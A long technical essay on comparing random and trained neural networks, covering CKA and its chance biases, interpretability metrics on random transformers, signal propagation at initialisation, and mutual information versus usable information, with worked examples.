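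To compute its simplest form, linear CKA, we record each network's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Call the resulting tables X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from taking the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations within each network, which gives one square table per network, and computing the cosine between the two tables. CKA is high when inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

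Rotating all of a network's activations, reordering its units or multiplying everything by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA but not canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they had proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between any two sets of activations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

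In a small example, each input is a pair of signs (a, b), each +1 or −1, and the four possible pairs are equally likely. One network outputs (a, b) and another outputs (10a, b). XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 400 and 4, and YᵀX has 40 and 4, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02), or 0.71. The table compares (a, b) with several other outputs.

| Second network's output | CKA with (a, b) | Mutual information with (a, b) |
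|---|---|---|
| (b, −a) | 1 | 2 bits |
| (5a, 5b) | 1 | 2 bits |
| (10a, b) | 0.71 | 2 bits |
| a | 0.71 | 1 bit |
| a × b | 0 | 1 bit |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same CKA, although one network keeps b and the other has lost it. Their CKA with each other is 0.99995. Linear CKA also doesn't detect the product a × b at all, because the product isn't linearly related to a and b.

CKA is also insensitive to small directions in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a test that deleted a layer's principal components (its directions of variation, ranked by size) one at a time, starting with the smallest. The CKA score changed only when the largest ones were deleted.

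### Random networks against trained ones

Kornblith and colleagues first tested whether CKA could match the layers of ten convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the average canonical correlation. They then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with different categories. The early layers were similar across the two datasets but much less similar to those of untrained networks.

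So training changes the arrangement of the inputs. But a low CKA doesn't mean the random network has lost information, since in the example above (a, b) could be the random network's representation and (10a, b) the trained network's.

A layer's similarity to its random start doesn't necessarily keep falling during training, either. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image networks for 4,000 epochs and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times, including before training. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, the first layer's activations late in training were more similar to the random ones than to those from the best early stopping point, which came before the network had fitted its training data perfectly. This didn't happen with plain stochastic gradient descent or in vision transformers.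 We therefore can't tell how much training a layer has had from a high similarity score against a random network.

### Similarity by chance

Ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated activations when there are few inputs and many units. An input's activations always have a positive, and usually large, dot product with themselves, so both networks' tables have large numbers along the diagonal whatever the networks compute.

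Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the size of this effect. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with P columns each and N rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With vectors as wide as GPT-2 small's (P = 768), this is 0.43 for 1,000 inputs, 0.07 for 10,000 and less than 0.01 for 100,000. A researcher who used 1,000 inputs could easily mistake 0.43 for moderate similarity.

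Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which removes the effect of the diagonal and can be slightly negative. They tested both versions on image networks and brain recordings from people looking at the same images. When they shuffled the brain recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image, ordinary CKA barely changed, but debiased CKA dropped to zero.

Shuffling can also correct other similarity scores, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Their method has four steps:

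1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's table and recompute the score, 200 times in their experiments.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ. If the two networks were unrelated, s would exceed τ at most 5% of the time.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If GPT-2's threshold with 1,000 inputs were 0.44, for example, a raw score of 0.50 would become 0.11.

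Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. Two twelve-layer networks have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is well above their average. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score each time, so that the threshold accounts for the search too.

They applied the correction to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some are trained on images and others on text. With raw CKA, a language model's similarity to vision models correlated at 0.86 with its capability. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. A different score, the fraction of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two networks share, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level is also far lower and doesn't depend on the networks' width.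 For n inputs it is 10/(n − 1), or about 1% for the 1,024 they used. This would make it a useful second score for comparing a random network with a trained one.

### Similarity inherited from the input

Shuffling removes chance similarity but not the similarity that comes from giving both networks the same inputs, as with the shared tokens in the GPT-2 comparison. A random layer roughly preserves the geometry of its input, so two random layers given the same inputs produce activations with roughly the same geometry.

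We can see this in a linear layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix W with m rows, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/m. For any two inputs x and y, the dot product of Wx and Wy is x·y on average, with a typical error of about |x||y|/√m, or 4% of |x||y| for 768 rows. A second random matrix gives nearly the same dot products, so CKA between the two layers is close to 1 when the inputs clearly differ. ReLU changes the dot products, but in nearly the same way in both networks when the layers are wide.

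Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two "random" image networks by adding large random noise to the weights of a trained one, which isn't quite the same as a fresh initialisation. On the first layer, the two noisy networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. The comparison used just 20 images, so some of this similarity was probably due to chance.

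To correct for similarities between the raw inputs, they find the multiple of the inputs' similarity table that best fits each network's own table, subtract it, and compute CKA on what remains. After this correction, the random pair scored lower (0.43) than the trained pair (0.72), as one would expect.

The correction helps mostly in early layers. Cui and colleagues also compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and counted how many of these pairs were clearly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs met this standard with corrected CKA, while none or 28% of them did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, almost none did with either version. Networks trained on related tasks can therefore score no higher than random ones.

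In a language model, one would mainly subtract the identity of the current token, which the same-token shuffle removes from the Gaussian estimate. The input table could contain 1 for each pair of samples with the same current token and 0 for every other pair.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Random networks also do well on scores meant to measure how understandable a network's internals are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector by adding up a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the model uses. To check this automatically, they ask a language model to describe the texts that activate a latent, then test whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

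In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent vector.

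In many settings, the latents from random models were about as easy to explain as those from trained models, while the control was near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of model about equally well. The gap between random and trained models was wider in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Among the larger models, those with replaced weights resembled the trained model more than those with the true initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement weights kept the scale of the trained ones.

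The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, the spread was lower and didn't grow in this way, so many latents detected only one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to explain, because a short description like "active on the word 'river'" fits them well.

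This is evidence against a broad version of Wentworth's claim, since even the last layers of a random transformer hold the current token in a form that a simple method can find. His argument depends only on a narrower version, which this result doesn't contradict because the current token's code never has to move to another position.

### Why similarity is not flow

A similarity score compares the activations at two places and doesn't take into account the weights applied to them next. Suppose a random and a trained network both output (10a, b) at some layer, so their CKA there is 1. If the next layer multiplies b by 100 in the trained network and by zero in the random one, only the trained network passes b on, but the CKA at the earlier layer is still 1.

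CKA barely registers directions in which activations vary little, so a high score between two layers of the same network can also hide small but important differences. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a very deep convolutional network, more than half of the layers were highly similar to the last one. To test whether the later layers were preserving the signal while adding small, important details, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding nothing that this classifier could use.

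## Treating the weights as unknown

Every measure so far has treated the network's weights as known. When Jenner objected that fixed random weights can preserve the whole input, Wentworth agreed but suggested that mutual information might still work if we treat the weights as unknown. It would then measure how much someone could learn about the input from the activations if they knew how the weights were produced but not their values.

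A simple identity links the two versions. If the input X is independent of the weights W, then

I(X;T|W) = I(X;T) + I(X;W|T).

The left side is the mutual information with known weights, averaged over possible weights. The first term on the right is Wentworth's version, and the second is the extra information the weights would give someone who already has the activations. The second term is never negative, so leaving the weights unknown cannot raise the mutual information. The independence condition holds for a random network, and it also holds after training if X is a new input drawn independently of the training data.

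The scrambler from the first section shows how large the drop can be. If we know the list, the output carries all 3 bits about a number from 0 to 7. If we don't know the list and every list is equally likely, an output of 5 is equally likely to have come from any of the eight numbers, so it carries 0 bits. But if two numbers go through the same unknown list, their outputs match exactly when the numbers match, so together the outputs carry 0.54 bits about the pair.

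### One random layer

A layer of random weights behaves in much the same way. Let the input x have d entries, and let T = Wx, where W has m rows and its entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance s²/d. The activation of unit i is

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ.

For a given x this is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian itself, with mean zero and variance

Σⱼ (s²/d) xⱼ² = s²|x|²/d.

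Different units use different weights, so their activations are independent. The distribution of T given x therefore depends on x only through its length |x|. For example, the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 and produce the same distribution of activations. The activations contain no information about the direction of the input, and if all inputs have the same length, they contain no information about the input at all.

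Offsets, activation functions and later random layers don't change this. Gaussian offsets add the same variance for every input, applying φ to T is only further processing, and the later layers' weights are independent of the first layer's. The input's length can be estimated fairly well from the average squared activation, with a typical error of about 2.6% for 768 units.

A language model's token embedding is a layer of this kind. In GPT-2, the input for each token is a list of 50,257 numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every input has Euclidean length 1. Ignoring position embeddings, a single token's embedding in an untrained GPT-2 carries 0 bits about which token it is if we treat the weights as unknown, but identifies the token completely if we know them.

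This means Wentworth's hypothesis is right in one sense. For anyone who doesn't know the weights, a random fully connected network discards everything about a single input except its length. This sense is relevant because the later layers' weights in a random network are independent of the earlier layers' weights. The later layers are therefore not adapted to how the earlier ones encode the signal, and training has to adapt them.

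However, an unknown code may be quick to learn, and mutual information with unknown weights doesn't distinguish a code that takes ten examples from one that takes ten million. In the linear layer above, anyone who sees d linearly independent inputs together with their activations can solve for W exactly. The activations then carry as much information as they did in Jenner's example.

### Several inputs through the same weights

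A random layer roughly preserves the geometry of its inputs, as the previous section showed. If two inputs pass through the same W, we can therefore estimate the angle between them from their activations, even without knowing W. With 768 units, the typical error in the cosine of that angle is about 0.04.

With more inputs, the joint distribution of the activations depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them, so rotating all the inputs together leaves this distribution unchanged.

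How much these angles reveal depends on the inputs. For text, they show which positions contain the same token, so an untrained embedding works like a substitution cipher. A single enciphered letter reveals nothing, but a reader who knows the language can often solve a long message from its pattern of repeats. Similarly, the vectors for a long passage could together carry a lot of information about the text, even though each carries none on its own. "Approximately all information" therefore applies only to one activation vector at a time.

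### What depth does to lengths and angles

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016), the authors worked out what happens to lengths and angles over many random layers. They gave the weights variance σw²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and the offsets variance σb². When the layers are very wide, random variation averages out, and simple formulas predict the typical squared length q and the correlation c between two inputs' activations. (These are the weighted sums, before the activation function.)

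With tanh, q settles at a fixed value q\*, often within four layers, whatever length the input had. So the one thing that a random layer reveals about a single input also fades with depth. Once the lengths have settled, the correlation changes from one layer to the next by the rule

c′ = (σw² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q\*,

where E means the average, and u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian numbers with variance q\* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. The slope of the rule at that point, called χ, determines what happens to inputs that are nearly identical:

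- If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Nearby inputs move closer together at each layer, and eventually all inputs produce almost the same activations.
- If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase. Nearby inputs move apart until every pair of different inputs has the same correlation, which is below 1.

Large weights favour chaos, while strong offsets favour order because they add the same numbers to every input's activations. The correlation between two inputs' activations takes about 20 layers to settle, much longer than the length of each activation vector takes. Simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer matched these predictions.

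For ReLU with σw² = 2 and no offsets, the rule has a closed form. ReLU removes half of the average squared activation and the weights double it again, so lengths stay the same and the correlation follows

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Two perpendicular inputs start with correlation c = 0. After one layer the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. Applying the formula again gives 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three.

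| Correlation of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The two pairs' values of c started 0.5 apart, and after ten layers they differ by less than 0.03. The differences in angle between inputs remain, but the values of c are squeezed into a narrow range near 1. The squeezing is slow because this network sits on the boundary between the phases. After l layers, the gap between c and 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/l², rather than exponentially as it would away from the boundary.

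### Which random networks can learn

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how fast the starting correlation fades. At layer l, the correlation's distance from its final value is roughly proportional to e^(−l/ξ), where the depth scale ξ is measured in layers. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ, so a network with χ = 0.9 has a depth scale of 9.5 layers, and ξ becomes infinite at the boundary.

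They then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With both datasets and two training algorithms, the networks could learn up to a depth of about 6ξ, which would be 57 layers for χ = 0.9. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, removes the boundary, and switching off just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

This is a difficulty for the scarce channels hypothesis. Some random networks nearly erase the differences between their inputs, but those networks fail to train, and engineers choose initial weights to avoid them. The networks that interest Wentworth have trained successfully, so they probably preserved a fair amount of those differences at initialisation. The hypothesis could still partly hold, because a network can learn even at a depth of 6ξ, where the differences have shrunk by a factor of about 400. The theory also covers only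 fully connected networks. A transformer's residual stream carries earlier vectors forward, which should make the differences shrink more slowly.

Schoenholz and colleagues left out ReLU because signal lengths in ReLU networks may never settle. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) adapts their derivation to ReLU networks with noise, where a depth scale also controls how far differences between inputs can travel.

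*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that no meaningful definition would connect it to correlations between inputs. Treating the weights as unknown partly answers this objection. A wide random layer then reveals only the lengths of its inputs and the angles between them, so as the angles fade, we lose information about the inputs.

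The depth scale describes the size of the signal, but how much information that represents depends on the phase, the width and the precision. In the ordered phase, the distance between two inputs' activations shrinks by a similar factor at each layer, so someone with exact numbers could work backwards and estimate how far apart the inputs began. On a computer, rounding would eventually hide the difference. The loss is more serious in the chaotic phase. The starting correlation survives only as a small deviation from the final one, and the random variation in a layer of 768 units, about 0.04, hides it after three or four depth scales.

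### Bounds that average over weights but know them

Tanner and Ughi (2021), in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations*, put this theory in terms of mutual information. They compute the mutual information separately for each draw of the weights, treating the weights as known, and then average over the draws. This is the left side of the identity above. It's easy to mistake for Wentworth's proposal because the definition includes an average over random weights. The mutual information would be infinite without noise, so they add Gaussian noise at every layer.

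They used Gaussian inputs, for which the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on the true mutual information. The GPT-2 measurement had no such guarantee. In tanh networks with 90 units per layer, the bound fell from each layer to the next. It was highest for σw close to 1 and σb close to 0, which is on the boundary between order and chaos. They also derived a formula that approximates the bound for wide networks, and it agreed well with the sampled values.

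If Tanner and Ughi had pooled the activations from many random networks before computing the covariances, positive and negative weights would have cancelled. Every covariance between input and activation would then have been zero, and so would the bound. Their result shows that, with known weights and a fixed amount of noise, some initialisations keep the signal larger relative to the noise than others do, but it doesn't cover the case where the reader lacks the weights.

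### Infinitely many, infinitely wide networks

In *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019) treat the starting weights as unknown, both before and after training. They consider an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks, all trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For a given input x, the networks' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance have exact formulas.

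Before training, the mean is zero for every input. In a fully connected network the variance depends only on the input's length, as in the single random layer. Training moves the mean towards a weighted combination of the training labels, where the labels of the training inputs most similar to x generally get the largest weights. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result that the average output on the training inputs converges to their labels.

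A small example shows how training can create information that doesn't depend on knowing the weights. Suppose training adjusts only the last layer of a wide tanh network, using two perpendicular inputs with labels 1 and −1. A new input is equally likely to have similarity 0.9 to the first and 0 to the second, or the reverse. All the inputs have the same length, and the untrained output has variance 1.

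Before training, the output has mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases, so it carries 0 bits about which new input came in. After training, the mean is 0.9 in one case and −0.9 in the other, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the output carries about 0.9 bits. Training has made information about the input available without knowledge of the weights, which is close to what Wentworth had in mind.

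Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi estimated mutual information for three-layer networks trained on artificial data with 30 input numbers and one target. Even after very long training, the output's information about the input was finite and, in their words, "quite small". When they stopped training at the best moment, the networks came close to the best possible trade-off between predicting the target and discarding information about the input, over a wide range of initial weight variances.

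Three things limit what this adds to the comparison. The estimate was a lower bound that could not exceed 6.9 nats, the logarithm of the batch size. It was for a single output number, which can hold little detail about the input. And as networks become infinitely wide, the relative change in their weights during training shrinks to zero, so infinitely wide networks are a poor guide to how hidden layers learn new features.

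Treating the weights as unknown can also change what the mutual information measures. In the 2025 discussion with Dalcy, Wentworth gave the example of the mutual information between a trained network's outputs on two prompts, given the prompts and the training data but not the weights. For a very wide random network, the two outputs are Gaussian with the correlation c from the rule above, so their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − c²) bits. With two perpendicular inputs and ReLU, this is 0.33 bits after three layers and 1.03 bits after ten. It increases with depth because the outputs for different inputs become more alike. The mutual information here measures how well one output predicts the other, and a high value can mean that the network barely distinguishes the two inputs.

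### Which distribution over trained weights?

For a random network, the distribution of the weights is the one that the programmer drew them from. A trained network has one set of weights and no obvious distribution, so we have to choose one. There are at least four candidates:

- **The spread over training runs.** We repeat the training with new starting weights and a new order of the data, and treat each final network as one draw.
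- **A Bayesian posterior.** Its density is proportional to p(w)e^(−L(w)), where p(w) is a prior distribution, such as the initial one, and L(w) is the total loss on the training data in nats.
- **A tempered posterior.** Its density is proportional to p(w)e^(−γL(w)). Setting γ to 0 gives back the random network if the prior is the initial distribution, 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and larger values concentrate on the weights with the lowest loss.
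- **Noise around one solution.** We take the trained weights and add random numbers to them.

The Bayesian approach and the approach based on training runs address different questions as well as using different methods. One commenter in the 2025 discussion pointed out that they give different results even for very wide networks, and favoured a tempered posterior with the temperature chosen to suit the question.

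Dalcy doubted that any ensemble of networks was the right thing to study. A trained network is a particular algorithm, and we may want to know what one of its circuits does with the activations it receives. Another network from the posterior probably won't have a similar circuit in the same place, so averaging over the posterior would erase the relationship we want to measure. Dalcy thought that a tempered posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the trained weights might be a good compromise. The reply was that even this might not preserve the circuit, and that we might also have to condition on the specific features of interest. That seems right, but we would then have to decide what the network computes before measuring it.

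Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, worked out the fourth option in detail. They add Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to the trained weights, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the network's output probabilities. The less a weight affects the output, the more noise it gets. The "effective information" in a layer is the mutual information between the input and the activations that the noisy weights produce. The idea is that if we can scramble some detail of the input without affecting the output, the network wasn't using it.

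We can try this on the single unit from the second section, which had random weights (0.41, −0.87, 0.26) and trained weights (5, 0.01, −0.02). We code the three input bits as +1 or −1, so that all inputs have the same length, and we take the weighted sum to be the log-odds that the unit assigns to one of two classes.

With β = 0.001, the noise on each trained weight has a standard deviation of about 0.4. This is much larger than the contributions of the second and third bits, so the sum carries only 1 bit. That is an improvement on exact mutual information, which counted all 3 bits. The random unit's predictions are less confident and more sensitive to its weights, so the noise on each weight is only about 0.07 and the unit keeps about 2.7 bits. By this measure, training made the unit more selective and reduced its information about the input.

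With β = 0.1, both units carry about a third of a bit, and nearly all of the difference disappears. Achille and colleagues call the noise "an arbitrary choice akin to a choice of unit" and warn against reading it as a posterior or as the randomness of training. But unlike a change of unit, which would rescale both scores equally, changing β can alter how the two networks compare. A comparison should therefore report the scores over a range of β values.

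They don't compare effective information before and after training either. In a small three-layer classifier, they found that the log-determinant of F grew as the network learned more complex boundaries. Their formula links a smaller F to less effective information, which suggests that training could raise effective information in such a network. Training had the opposite effect on the single unit above, so we shouldn't expect effective information to change in the same direction in all networks.

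### Swapping the hidden units

A more basic problem with averaging over training runs is that hidden units have no natural order. If we swap two units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes the same function. Every order is equally likely in the random starting weights, and this remains true after training because standard training algorithms apply the same rule to every unit. Starting with two units swapped therefore leads to the same trained network with those two units swapped.

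Suppose a network has learned to represent eight equally likely inputs with eight hidden units, a different one of which fires for each input. If we know the weights, seeing which unit fired tells us the input, so the layer carries 3 bits. If we don't know the weights, the unit that fired is equally likely to stand for any of the eight inputs, so the layer carries 0 bits, even though training has given it a perfect code. Before training, it carried at most 3 bits and perhaps none.

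The network's output can still identify the input correctly, because the outgoing weights are permuted along with the units. So the output carries 3 bits about the input, while the hidden layer before it carries none. The data processing inequality rules this out only when the output depends on the input solely through the hidden activations. Here the output also depends on the unknown weights, which training has matched to the code in the hidden layer. The inequality holds in a random network, where the layers' weights are independent, but it can fail in a trained one, so we can't follow the information from layer to layer.

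If the order of the units is unknown, the layer carries only information that doesn't depend on which unit is which. If the network had instead learned to represent the eight inputs by having 0 to 7 units fire, the count would reveal the input and the layer would carry 3 bits. Both codes are equally useful to the next layer, but the mutual information is 3 bits for the count and 0 for the original code. The same symmetry applies to the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's residual stream, since we can reorder them without changing the network's output if we also reorder all the weights that read from them and write to them.

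A full Bayesian posterior has the same problem, because it gives equal weight to all 40,320 orderings of eight units. Small noise around one solution avoids this problem because it never swaps two units, so the layer in the example would keep its 3 bits. Another option is to match the units across training runs before comparing them. The score would then depend on the matching method, and networks that have learned different codes may have no good match.

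### Is it practical?

For random fully connected networks, we hardly need to estimate anything. The derivation above shows what we can learn from one input, and the correlation rule shows what happens to pairs of inputs as depth increases. We can check the theory by drawing more random networks, which takes very little computation.

Mutual information is much harder to estimate for trained networks than for randomly initialised ones, because each draw of the weights requires a complete training run. A hundred draws might be reasonable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Running more inputs through the same trained network doesn't replace new draws of the weights. Sampling from a Bayesian posterior over millions of weights is itself hard. Even for infinitely wide networks, where the distribution of outputs for each input is known exactly, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi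 could only bound the mutual information.

Adding noise around one solution requires only one trained network, so it is the most practical of the four methods. But GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁶ entries, and anyone using the method would have to approximate it. They would still face the problem of estimating mutual information for vectors with 768 entries.

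A study of small networks could reasonably compare outputs over many training runs, because outputs, unlike hidden units, have a fixed order. That would test whether training makes information available at the output to an observer who doesn't know the weights, but not how the information got there. Wentworth wasn't confident that the approach was computationally tractable, and thought something else would probably be more useful.

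## Measuring the information a limited decoder can use

Jenner had already suggested that if a random network passes information on in a form that is hard to use, the right replacement for mutual information might resemble the measure that Xu, Zhao and colleagues defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Under their measure, the amount of information depends on the decoder, so a layer can hold all the information about an input and still provide none that a simple decoder can use.

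### The definition

Let X be the decoder's input, such as a layer's activations, and let Y be a target, such as whether a word is a noun. The predictive family V is the set of decoders we allow. Each decoder f takes a value x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible y. It can also take an empty input, written ∅, in which case it predicts Y without any information about X.

A decoder pays −log₂ f[x](y) bits when the true answer is y. This cost is 1 bit if it gave the true answer a probability of 1/2, and 0.15 bits if it gave it 0.9. The definition then has three parts:

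- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cost that any decoder in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when it sees X.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost when the decoder sees only ∅.
- I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is the usable information, the saving that comes from seeing X.

If Y is a fair coin toss and the best decoder always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the usable information is 1 − 0.15, or 0.85 bits.

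Xu and colleagues also require that, for every prediction a decoder in V can make, V contains a decoder that makes that prediction regardless of its input. The best decoder with access to X then predicts Y at least as well as the best decoder without it, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

When V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller family that can still output any fixed set of probabilities, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and usable information lies between zero and the mutual information. So if a transformer is injective both before and after training, training cannot change the mutual information, but it can change the usable information.

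The R² that researchers commonly report for linear decoders is another special case of usable information, rescaled. R² is the share of a numerical target's variance that a linear fit explains. If the decoders are linear and predict the target with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is R² multiplied by the target's total variance.

### Why computation can raise it

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A decoder that can only read English gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain one. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although under the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these results are consistent because processing creates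 no new information about the target and only makes existing information easier to use.

Usable information is also asymmetric, unlike mutual information. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. If V contains only fast algorithms, the primes give full usable information about the product, while the product gives almost none about the primes.

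Limiting the family of decoders also makes estimation easier. McAllester and Stratos's limit on certified estimates applies to methods that must work for any distribution, whereas here we only need to estimate how well the best decoder in a known family performs. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for linear decoders whose weights cannot exceed a fixed size. With 100,000 samples, the error is below about 0.13 nats at least 99% of the time if the inputs and targets are vectors of length at most 1. The bound does not depend on the vectors' dimension.

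### The exclusive-or of two bits

Suppose a and b are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The pair (a, b) determines Y, so the mutual information between the pair and Y is 1 bit.

A linear decoder computes a score ua + vb + c and turns it into a probability that Y is 1, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The average score is c both for the two inputs where a and b agree, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and for the two where they differ. Any prediction other than 1/2 therefore raises the loss on some inputs by more than it lowers it on the others. The best the decoder can do is output 1/2 for every input, which gives an average loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

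Now let a layer with two ReLU units process the pair:

| a, b | Y | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder can add the two activations and check whether the sum is above 1. Large weights can bring its confidence arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. The layer merges two of the four inputs, which reduces its mutual information with the input from 2 bits to 1.5. Despite this loss, the layer makes Y easier to predict with a linear decoder.

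In this case a wide random layer also works, so training isn't needed to build such a layer. For example, the layer could have 768 ReLU units that each compute ReLU(w₁a + w₂b), where w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal weights. When a and b agree, units whose weights have the same sign have an average activation of 0.80, and units whose weights have opposite signs average 0.33. These averages swap when a and b differ.

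A linear decoder can therefore add up the units whose two weights have opposite signs and subtract the others. The result divided by 768 is about 0.23 when a and b differ and −0.23 when they agree. It varies by only about 0.035 between random draws of the weights, so the two cases are far apart in almost every random layer of this size. The decoder doesn't need to know the weights, because it can learn a suitable combination from labelled examples. The usable information is again about 1 bit, even though the layer is untrained.

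So random weights do not make information unusable in general, but this result depends on the target being simple. Suppose the input is 20 bits and Y indicates whether an odd number of them are −1. A layer of 20 ReLU units designed for this task makes Y linearly readable. A rough count suggests that the decoder would need hundreds of thousands of random units, because it has to classify about a million different inputs using units unrelated to the task. Whether a random network passes on usable information therefore depends on the target, even when the network and decoder family are fixed.

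### From random weights to a trained network

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) tracked usable information through training on a task that involves a checkerboard of red and green squares. The correct response is to reach for the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. One target is red and the other green, and their positions are randomly assigned to left and right, so the correct direction is the exclusive-or of the main colour and the layout of the targets. Once the network has computed the direction, it no longer needs the colour.

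Their smallest network had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 ReLU units. They trained it for 100 epochs to predict only the direction. At each epoch and for each layer, they trained a separate decoder to predict the direction or the colour from 1,250 sets of activations. They then measured the decoder's loss on 3,750 new sets and subtracted it from the target's entropy. Since the decoder may not be the best possible, the result is a lower bound on the mutual information.

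Trained from random weights, the network ended with 1 bit of usable direction information and about 0 bits of usable colour information in its last layer. Earlier layers kept more colour information. The last layer's three activations were plotted at epochs 0, 10, 20 and 100. By epoch 100, inputs with different directions had separated, and red and green boards with the same direction lay on top of each other.

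Larger networks with 10 or 20 colours and as many directions gave a similar final result, and the results held across several random initialisations. But in the larger networks, the last layer had almost no usable colour information throughout training, so the absence of this information from a trained layer does not prove that training removed it.

The choice of decoder affects these curves. Kleinman and colleagues' decoder had 224 hidden units, while the network had 29. A decoder that size can compute an exclusive-or itself, so it can find the direction from an early layer that keeps the colour and the layout but has not combined them. This may be why every layer of the trained network had a lot of usable direction information. A linear decoder would have shown more clearly where the network combined the colour and the layout.

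They then changed the starting point by training the network to report the colour for 20 epochs before training it to report the direction for 80. After the switch, usable colour information fell but stayed well above zero. In the last layer, the representations of red and green boards overlapped for one direction and stayed apart for the other. Averaged over eight random starts, networks with longer colour training kept more colour information and did worse on new examples.

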